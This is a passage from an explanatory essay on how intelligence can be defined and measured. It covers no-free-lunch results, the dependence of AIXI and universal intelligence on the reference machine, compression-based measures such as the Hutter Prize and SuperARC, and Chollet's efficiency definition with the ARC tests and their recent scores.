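Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that counting all datasets equally amounts to choosing data with nothing in it to learn. They derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from the fact that hardly any long string can be produced by a program much shorter than itself. A model that predicts a dataset's labels well can also be used to compress them, because one can store the model and a record of its errors in place of the labels. No program can compress random labels much, so once a random dataset is large enough, no model of limited size can predict its labels appreciably better than chance.

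Goldblum and colleagues then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For most of the tables they tried, and for standard sets of images, the result was much smaller than a plain list of the labels. They also trained a type of network designed for images on tables about subjects such as airline delays, turning each row into a picture with one pixel per column. The networks still predicted well, although they were built to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and the positions of these pixels meant nothing. Goldblum and colleagues credit this almost entirely to the networks' bias towards simple solutions. They found the same bias in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, were biased towards repetitive sequences.

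This is good evidence that many problems share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle them. However, people chose to collect and label these datasets, presumably because they expected to find a pattern. Problems in which nobody has found a pattern are less likely to become datasets.

None of this refutes Wolpert's theorem. When Lattimore and Hutter argued that Occam's razor provides a free lunch, Wolpert replied that they had assumed a prior that favours short programs. Lattimore and Hutter do prove that some algorithm beats guessing under such a prior, but they call this result "extremely weak" because it does not show by how much. They also describe an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. It does well on structured problems, but only if the examples are varied enough. Suppose the task is to label the sixteen 4-bit strings from 0000 to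 1111 by their first bit. If the algorithm is trained on only the first eight, which are all labelled 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", and the algorithm gets the other eight wrong. Randomly chosen examples would very likely reveal the real rule.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes relative from absolute justification. A learning method can be justified relative to a set of assumptions, meaning that it works well if they suit the problem. No set of assumptions is justified absolutely, for every possible problem. A learner can therefore be general in the useful sense if its assumptions suit the world it is in.

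### How the weights decide the ranking

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the assumptions are in the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

In the earlier example with three environments, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, a generalist narrowly beat a specialist, about 0.278 to 0.25. Suppose the same environments have descriptions of 1, 4 and 6 bits on another reference machine. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/64. The specialist, which is perfect in the first environment and useless in the others, now scores 0.5. The generalist, with values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, scores 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.014, or about 0.364. The specialist is now well ahead, although both agents behave as before and each description's length has changed by only one bit.

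*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. It uses a version of the measure with discounted rewards, in which every score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the AIXI for one reference machine begins by pressing button A. Another reference machine has a very short program for a world where the reward is 0 forever ("hell") if the agent's first action is A, and 1 forever ("heaven") if it is anything else. If this world has 99.9% of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with B scores at least 0.999. The weighting still counts as universal because every other computable environment keeps some share of the remaining 0.1%.

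An AIXI built for the new machine would press B. But Leike and Hutter also construct priors that make AIXI itself behave badly. Under the *indifference prior*, an AIXI that counts rewards over only a fixed number of rounds has no reason to prefer any action. On the corresponding machine, every program begins with a key that has one bit for each round. The machine swaps the agent's two buttons in every round whose bit is 1. All keys are equally long, so they have equal weight. Suppose there is only one round, and some environment gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. This machine has two equally weighted copies of that environment, one with the buttons swapped, so A and B each have an expected reward of 0.5. With more rounds, AIXI still cannot learn anything useful, because whether the buttons were swapped in one round is no guide to the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, including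 pressing buttons at random.

The *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow any given computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. For the policy of always pressing A, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of all environments until the agent presses something else, and then sends it to hell. If a reference machine gives this environment 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to ending up in hell if it presses B. Pressing B is then worth less than 0.01, even if the other 1% brings perfect reward. If always pressing A is worth 0.02, AIXI will press A. It gets no evidence against hell by doing so, because both hypotheses predict the same results until it presses B.

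Any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, can therefore score close to the top on some machine. AIXI has the highest score on the machine it was built for, and with the right dogmatic prior it behaves just like the chosen policy for as long as the rewards matter, so the policy scores almost as highly on that machine. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it follow a terrible policy will also score close to the bottom on an ordinary machine.

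Dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. Without them, one agent beats another only if it does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats any other in this sense. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, some computable environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival at the point where they diverge.

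### Why prediction is less fragile

Changing the reference machine does much less harm in prediction. The number of mistakes Solomonoff induction makes on a deterministic computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the machine changes that complexity by at most a constant. If a machine has no programs shorter than 1,000 bits, this bound cannot guarantee fewer than 1,000 mistakes. But the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, and hypotheses that were wrong lose weight.

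An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it can remain wrong forever about the results of another. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this policy and so do worse than random guessing. The exception is an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, which succeeds at sequence prediction whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

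### Natural machines and extra exploration

One possible remedy is to allow only "natural" reference machines. The machines behind these results are contrived, but it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to do so in 2010. He looked for a stable probability distribution over all machines, based on how likely one machine is to simulate another given the length of the program required. The machines with the highest probabilities could have counted as natural, but he found that no such distribution exists.

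Another proposal is to start from some ordinary machine and admit only machines that can simulate it, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since the key needs one bit for every round. It would do much less to exclude dogmatic priors. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs fewer than ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. When the ordinary machine simulates the dogmatic one, most of the extra bits describe the policy, and "always press A" takes very few bits to describe. Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary machine.

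Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter argue that AIXI has trouble because it must start collecting discounted rewards before it knows much about its environment, so it relies heavily on its prior and may never test it. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration. In any computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value eventually shrinks to zero, whichever machine it uses.

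This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position. If BayesExp falls into a trap where every action earns nothing, anything it does from then on counts as optimal. To get the guarantee, it also has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also leaves the measure unchanged, so Υ, the universal intelligence score, would still depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and they leave open what a good standard for general agents would be.

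### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two prominent figures in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, started the argument on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). As quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which humans play badly because they cannot hold enough of the possible continuations in memory. In an earlier talk, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he made the related point that people can think only of problems they are able to imagine.

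Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so their architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and built 747s.

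LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better is no longer very difficult to write. They doubt it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if this is true, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

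Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about Turing machines is too strong. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a second program that runs the first on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the first program gets every bit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Solomonoff induction avoids this only because it isn't computable. A laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, but that alone doesn't make it generally intelligent, because a machine that can run any program won't necessarily find the right one from experience.

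His point about chess and aircraft is stronger. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for, but that range would have to be defined very broadly to include designing a 747.

LeCun's side is right that humans are far from universal. Nobody could learn a typical rule for sorting all 2²⁰ (about a million) 20-bit strings into two groups, because the rule would take about a million bits to write down. But such a rule has no pattern, so failing to learn it is weak evidence about intelligence. Chess and echolocation are better examples of human limits, because they have plenty of structure and humans are still poor at them.

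Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for specialised systems, but the theorem implies that specialists do no better than generalists when all problems are weighted equally. The argument from limited resources is more persuasive. A system that spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and a network trained on several tasks can get worse at them when they compete for its capacity. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, so we need experiments to find out how much specialisation helps. Goldblum and colleagues point out that machine learning has been moving away from specialisation, with a few general architectures replacing many specialised ones.

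Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Although they object to the word "general", their goal is broader than one of the definitions they reject, in which Hassabis asks for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can.

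They do not define "useful" and consider the choice of definition largely separate from their argument, but it matters a good deal for comparing systems. If one system learns languages in a day and protein chemistry in a year, and another does the reverse, no one can rank them by speed of learning without first deciding how much each task counts.

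## Intelligence as compression and prediction

A second group of definitions equates intelligence with the ability to find patterns in data, without reference to reward. The measure is how well a system predicts what comes next, or how briefly it can record what it has seen. Prediction and compression are mathematically almost the same, which is why Goldblum and colleagues could use trained networks to compress labels.

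### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender transmits a sequence of symbols to a receiver who has the same predictor. If the predictor gives the next symbol a probability of p, the sender can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one that was almost certain takes almost none.

A method called arithmetic coding achieves this. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible sequences, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify the sequence's slice, and a slice half as wide takes one more digit. The receiver runs the same predictor, works out the same slices and reads off the sequence. The message is less than 2 bits longer than the sum of the individual symbols' ideal code lengths, according to *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin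 and Zhang, 2026).

Two predictors assign probabilities to the symbols in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. One gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each at every step. The other does the same for the first symbol, but from then on gives a 90% probability to a change from the previous symbol.

| Part of the sequence | Cost with the first predictor | Cost with the second |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol | 1 bit | 1 bit |
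| Six changes | 6 bits | 0.91 bits |
| Final repeat | 1 bit | 3.32 bits |
| Total | 8 bits | 5.23 bits |

The second predictor saves almost 3 bits, although its one mistake takes more bits than all its correct predictions together. If it had assigned a change 99.9% probability each time, the total would have been about 11 bits, worse than guessing. Short codes therefore require accurate probabilities as well as correct predictions.

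Any compressor can also serve as a predictor. Suppose a program compresses a record to 20 bits if the next symbol is 0 and to 23 bits if it is 1. Each extra bit halves the implied probability, so 0 is eight times as likely as 1, and the program in effect predicts 0 with probability of about 89%.

If the receiver doesn't already have the predictor, the sender has to transmit it too. The message's total length is then the length of the predictor plus the length of the encoded data. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best explanation is the one that makes this total smallest.

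### From compression to intelligence

The argument that compression amounts to intelligence has four steps:

1. A system that predicts data well can compress it well, and vice versa.
2. To compress rich data extremely well, a system has to learn the regularities of whatever produced the data.
3. A system that has learned those regularities can also predict new cases.
4. A system that can predict what will happen can act well.

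Step 1 is a theorem. Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of language models, has defended step 2 with the example of a detective story, retold in *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026). To predict the name of the culprit accurately, a system needs some grasp of the clues, lies and motives. That is plausible, but predicting the name improves compression very little. With eight equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves 3 bits when the detective says the name, in a book that takes hundreds of thousands of bits to store. A compressor can make a lot of progress by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases before it needs to understand the plot.

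Step 3 holds if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, or from one with much the same structure. Every learner needs an assumption of this kind.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move, but to play well they also have to search through possible moves and replies and prefer some results to others. Data about what other agents did may also reveal little about actions none of them took. AIXI needs a planning method and a reward as well as Solomonoff induction, its method of prediction.

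### The C-test and the Hutter Prize

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo devised the C-test in the late 1990s. Like many IQ tests, it asks people or programs to continue sequences of letters. It rates each puzzle's difficulty by the algorithmic complexity of its rule, whereas IQ testers rate it by how many people get the puzzle wrong. The sequence a, d, g, j follows a short rule, while a sequence that alternates between two such patterns needs a longer one. To make this complexity computable, the C-test uses Levin's measure, which also counts running time.

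This defines difficulty without reference to any human population. However, the tasks are narrow, and someone could write a program that solves only letter sequences.

The Hutter Prize uses a much larger and messier sequence. Marcus Hutter has funded the prize since 2006, and entrants now compete to compress a one-gigabyte extract from English Wikipedia, earning €5,000 for each 1% improvement on the record. The organisers' *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that intelligence is hard to define but file size can be measured exactly, and that a better compressor of human knowledge probably has to be smarter. In July 2026 Vladimir Ivanov set a record of about 100.4 million bytes, which is about a tenth of the original size, or about 0.8 bits per byte of text. The record in 2019 was about 116.7 million bytes.

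The total includes the decompression program, because otherwise an entrant could put the whole extract inside the program and submit an empty file. The essay *Hutter Prize* points out that this rule also excludes large language models. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text has to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. On a one-gigabyte file, the essay says, a model like GPT-5 would score very poorly.

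Successful entries also depend on a lot of engineering. Hugging Face's *cmix-obias* page describes an entry from July 2026 that improved the record by about 1%. It made an earlier program 76% faster, used the time saved to run a small neural network, and added another network that takes up only 23,002 bytes. The prize therefore measures prediction under tight limits on size and running time, and gives little credit for broad knowledge that can be applied to many different texts.

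### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, using a test named after the ARC reasoning puzzles. Hector Zenil, who led the group, told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that they define superintelligence as flawless abstraction of the key features of data and flawless prediction wherever prediction is possible, a standard humans don't meet.

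In one experiment, three forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple underlying structure, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages to generate given sequences of numbers. Most of the programs that worked only printed the sequence ChatGPT had been given.

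The main scores come from a third task, in which each model had to find a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a real formula, ρ₂ is the share for which it only listed the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ is the share for which it printed the sequence. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more compact answers. Wrong answers score zero. The table gives some of the results.

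| Model | Real formula | Listed positions | Printed | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Newer models generally did worse than older ones from the same company. ChatGPT's score fell from 0.042 to zero between versions 4.5 and 5, Claude's from 0.033 to zero between versions 3.7 and 4, and Gemini's from 0.008 to zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at fundamental algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities.

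The zeros are weaker evidence of decline than they look. Any of these models can copy a short string, and a model that copied all 100 would score about 0.008, while one that always tried to find a real formula and failed would score zero. The newer models may therefore have lost points partly because they attempted a different kind of answer. If a string has no program shorter than itself, printing it is the best possible answer, but it still earns only a hundredth of the credit under this scoring.

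Only the group's own method, which they place alongside AIXI, gets a perfect score, and they say it does so by design. The method runs enormous numbers of tiny programs, records which short strings they produce, and combines the results to explain longer strings. The group also uses it to measure how compact the models' answers are. They acknowledge that its complexity estimates depend on the size of the blocks it cuts a string into, and that it can miss patterns that span blocks.

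The models scored much higher when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memory of familiar sequences and left the whole-number sequences out of the main ranking. That is reasonable if the aim is to test abstraction from scratch, although mathematicians also recognise familiar sequences and use what they know about them.

The results are also hard to reconcile with what recent models can do. Nautilus mentions an amateur who solved a 60-year-old mathematical problem using ChatGPT, which supplied the main logical breakthrough. Zenil replies that such systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic systems that follow explicit rules. He also says that pattern matching has achieved more than he expected.

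### Bits and benchmark scores

Language models allow a more direct check, since one can measure both how well they compress text and how well they do on other tasks. In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that benchmark scores rose almost linearly across models as the number of bits per character fell, as Qin and Zhang report.

This correlation supports the argument better than any single test does, because the benchmarks did not require the models to compress anything. But it covers only one kind of system, and larger models trained on more data may improve at both compression and the benchmarks for the same reason. The finding therefore does not show that every good compressor would do well on the benchmarks. The Hutter Prize programs, for example, compress text very well but cannot answer questions about it.

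The 2024 finding also covers only models working alone, but many now use search engines, programming tools and programs that check their answers. Qin and Zhang extend the measure to such systems. They ask how many bits someone would have to send a system for it to reconstruct a target, if it already has the task description and all its tools. They define a tool's value as the average number of bits it saves.

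Suppose a chess model gives 20% of its probability to illegal moves on each move. A tool that checks legality can remove these and rescale the rest, which makes every legal move 1.25 times as likely. This saves log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits per move, or about 13 bits over 40 moves.

Some tasks, such as designing a protein that performs a certain function, have many acceptable answers. The sender can then run the system with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, until one produces an acceptable answer, and transmit the number of that seed. Identifying one of 1,024 seeds takes 10 bits. If none of them works, the sender encodes the original target exactly. The sender uses one more bit to indicate which method it used.

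Qin and Zhang tested this measure on reversed text, chess moves, proteins, question answering with retrieved documents, and short summaries of stories. Tools and other components reduced the number of bits in all five. The measure can show progress even on tasks where two systems almost always fail, because one may still give the right answer a much higher probability than the other. But the experiments were small, and when tools interact, the value of each depends on the order they are added in.

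Unlike the Hutter Prize, this measure doesn't count the size of the system. A system with the answers in its database would need almost no bits, so the results depend on choosing tasks whose answers the system doesn't already have.

### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites the same observations in shorthand. Both the laws and the shorthand compress the record, but only the laws improve our understanding of the planets.

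A defender of compression can reply that Kepler's method compresses the data far better than shorthand once there are enough observations. Suppose each observation takes 100 bits and shorthand halves this, while Kepler's laws take 2,000 bits to state and leave 10 bits of corrections for each observation. For 1,000 observations, the shorthand takes 50,000 bits and the laws with their corrections take 12,000. Unlike the shorthand, the laws also help to predict the next observation.

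With only 20 observations, though, the shorthand takes 1,000 bits and the laws take 2,200, so the shorter record is the less illuminating one. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression results from understanding but is not identical to it. They argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes some facts predictable, so a person doesn't have to store them separately.

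They also argue that people value laws as brief as Kepler's because people need to show others that they understand something, and to teach it, and brief laws fit into a conversation or a lesson. A machine trained only to predict has no such need, so it might understand a subject in a form too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Where new concepts come from

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object that prediction and compression always start from existing concepts and do not explain where those concepts came from. A young child may think that pouring water into a taller, narrower glass makes more water. They argue that the child lacks the concept of a quantity that stays the same when its shape changes, and that more data alone will not supply it. They say the same about scientific revolutions. One of their examples is Kepler's ellipses, which Queloz and Beckmann treat as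 a model case of compression.

The two descriptions of Kepler are compatible, because a new concept can make a shorter description of the observations possible. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory could fit it only with extra adjustments, while general relativity covered both the orbit and the older observations with one compact set of equations. Solomonoff induction considers every program, including those that use concepts nobody has thought of.

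However, this does not explain how a mind without time to test every program finds the right concept. Compression is therefore more useful for judging a new theory than for explaining how someone came up with it.

Wang and Ji also object that performance-based definitions, such as Legg and Hutter's, would classify a huge look-up table as intelligent. A compression-based definition can avoid this if it includes the size of the program, because a table that lists every answer separately doesn't compress anything.

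### Benefiting from predictions

A file compressor has no goals and does not act on the patterns it finds. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour. They claim only that compression is necessary for the kind of comprehension involved in science and mathematics.

Chen compared six definitions of intelligence and found that those based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but don't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefits. In January 2026, Chen therefore proposed the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. It divides predictions into spontaneous and reactive ones, and adds the concept of "gainability" to cover the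 benefits.

Chen intends the definition for comparing humans with AI systems, and wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for people and for machines. The definition requires a system to gain from its predictions as well as make them, so it rightly excludes the file compressor, which gains nothing from its predictions.

But the definition also brings back the problem of goals. Suppose one person forecasts rain correctly 90% of the time and never takes an umbrella, while another is right 70% of the time and always acts on the forecast. The second may stay drier, but the first may not mind getting wet. Judging who benefits more requires knowing what each of them wants, and ranking them also requires deciding how to weigh accuracy against benefit.

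## Intelligence as efficiency in learning and search

Suppose two agents play a game equally well, but one learned it from ten practice games and the other needed ten million. Most people would call the quick learner more intelligent. Testing how well the agents now play or predict the game would not distinguish them. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, would distinguish them only if it counted the rewards that the slow learner missed while practising. Several researchers have therefore proposed defining intelligence by what an agent achieves relative to the resources it uses, such as examples or attempts.

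### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He distinguishes the learner, which studies a task, from the "skill program" it produces, which performs the task without learning anything more. A chess engine is a skill program, so its strength doesn't measure the intelligence of whatever produced it, which may be a team of engineers.

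A program's skill at a task is its average score over all the tests the task could involve. A learner's scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that it can learn to a threshold of skill. Someone has to choose the values and thresholds. To measure human-like intelligence, for example, Chollet would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life.

The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Take the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and call its length L bits.

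- Priors, P, are the share of those L bits that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of its training, added up and divided by L. If the learner fails to absorb an example, the same information counts as new next time, so slow learning raises E, which can exceed 1.
- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the share of the L bits that would still be missing if one had the learner's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Chollet's text calls this the share "explained", but his formula gives the share left over.

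The intelligence of the learner is then

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ Pr(C) × G / (P + E) ]

θ is the skill threshold and w is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the learner to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of that course. A learner scores highly if it reliably reaches a valuable level of skill, on tasks that differ a lot from its training, with little built-in knowledge and little experience.

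Suppose the shortest good program for a game is 100 bits long, w × θ is 1, and every learner always reaches the threshold. The quick learner starts with 40 of those bits and gets 6 more from each of its ten examples. The slow learner also starts with 40 bits but averages only 0.001 bits of new information from each of its ten million examples, or 10,000 bits in total. A third learner starts with the whole solution.

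| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Solution built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Experience, E | 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty, G | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.4 | about 0.004 | 0 |

The quick learner scores about 100 times as much as the slow one. The real gap would probably be wider, because ten million examples would cover more of the situations in the test, which would lower the slow learner's G. The learner with the built-in solution scores zero no matter how well it plays. Chollet's definition therefore excludes the gigantic look-up table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent.

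It also conflicts with the view that intelligence is compression. Chollet imagines a program that learns to label points on a line. Its first two examples are −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true, and the shortest rule that fits them is "true if positive". The next point, −0.1, is true. The short rule mislabels it, but a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that the shortest summary of the past would discard.

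The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but the longer program, which copies the nearest label, would also have failed if −0.1 had been false. Solomonoff induction would have kept both rules under consideration.

### What nobody can compute

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate P, E or G exactly. The formula also requires an average over every task in the scope and a sum over every course of training. Like universal intelligence, the score depends on the reference machine. Suppose the solution to the game takes 100 more bits to describe on another machine, and the learners' initial states supply all of them. For the quick learner, P rises to 0.7, E falls to 0.3 and G falls to 0.2, so its score drops from 0.4 to 0.2 although its behaviour hasn't changed.

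Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors, choosing a level of skill they can all reach, and seeing which reaches it with the least experience. This is workable, but it cannot rank an agent that quickly becomes competent and then stops improving against one that learns slowly but ends up far more skilled. Chollet accepts that efficiency can't be meaningfully compared between systems that reach very different levels. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, suggests more broadly that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

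### The ARC tests

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that controls for the quantities he could not compute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a line grows until it meets another line, turning whenever it hits a wall. The test-taker works out the rule and draws the answer for a new grid. Everyone gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles use only ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry, which keeps priors similar. Some of the puzzles are private, so developers cannot build their answers into a system.

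The score on this first version is the share of puzzles solved. Chollet conceded that it does not measure how much generalisation each puzzle requires, and that nobody had shown that it predicts success at anything else.

The best programs' scores rose slowly at first and then quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations, and that an entry in the foundation's 2024 competition reached 53.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

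Version 2 came out in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and Opus 5 later scored 90.4%.

Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and then reach it, over a series of levels that get harder.

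This version measures efficiency directly. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the testers stop an agent at about five times the human count to save money. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating the human is capped.

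The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that ten people tried each game and at least two of them finished every level. A typical person might not be able to finish all 135 games.

| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
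| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release in March 2026, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best score as 0.37%, under a scoring rule the foundation has since revised. Opus 5 took the lead in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto.

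The last column shows how much the result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game when it kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. No leading model had previously got past the first level of that game. Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, but software custom-made for the test is not.

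That seems a sensible place to draw the line. The people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier, so the setup behind the 99.9% score is arguably closer to theirs. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two setups. With its provider's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

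### Do high scores show efficiency?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, run with its provider's features and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after models could finish the games. But once a leading model works out how a game functions, it usually needs about as few actions as a person.

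But the score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that computation between moves is not counted, so an agent can consider thousands of possible moves before making one. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. It also estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's $342 covers much more than electricity, so it isn't directly comparable with that estimate, but a measure that included energy use would almost certainly put the humans ahead.

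The larger omission is training. Chollet's formula counts any relevant information a learner brings to the test as priors. Most of the text a language model is trained on would count for little because it is irrelevant to coloured grids, but practice on similar games would count for a lot. A developer can generate millions of puzzles in the style of a test, have a model solve them, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 was tested, for example, its reasoning correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta without being told which colours the numbers stood for.

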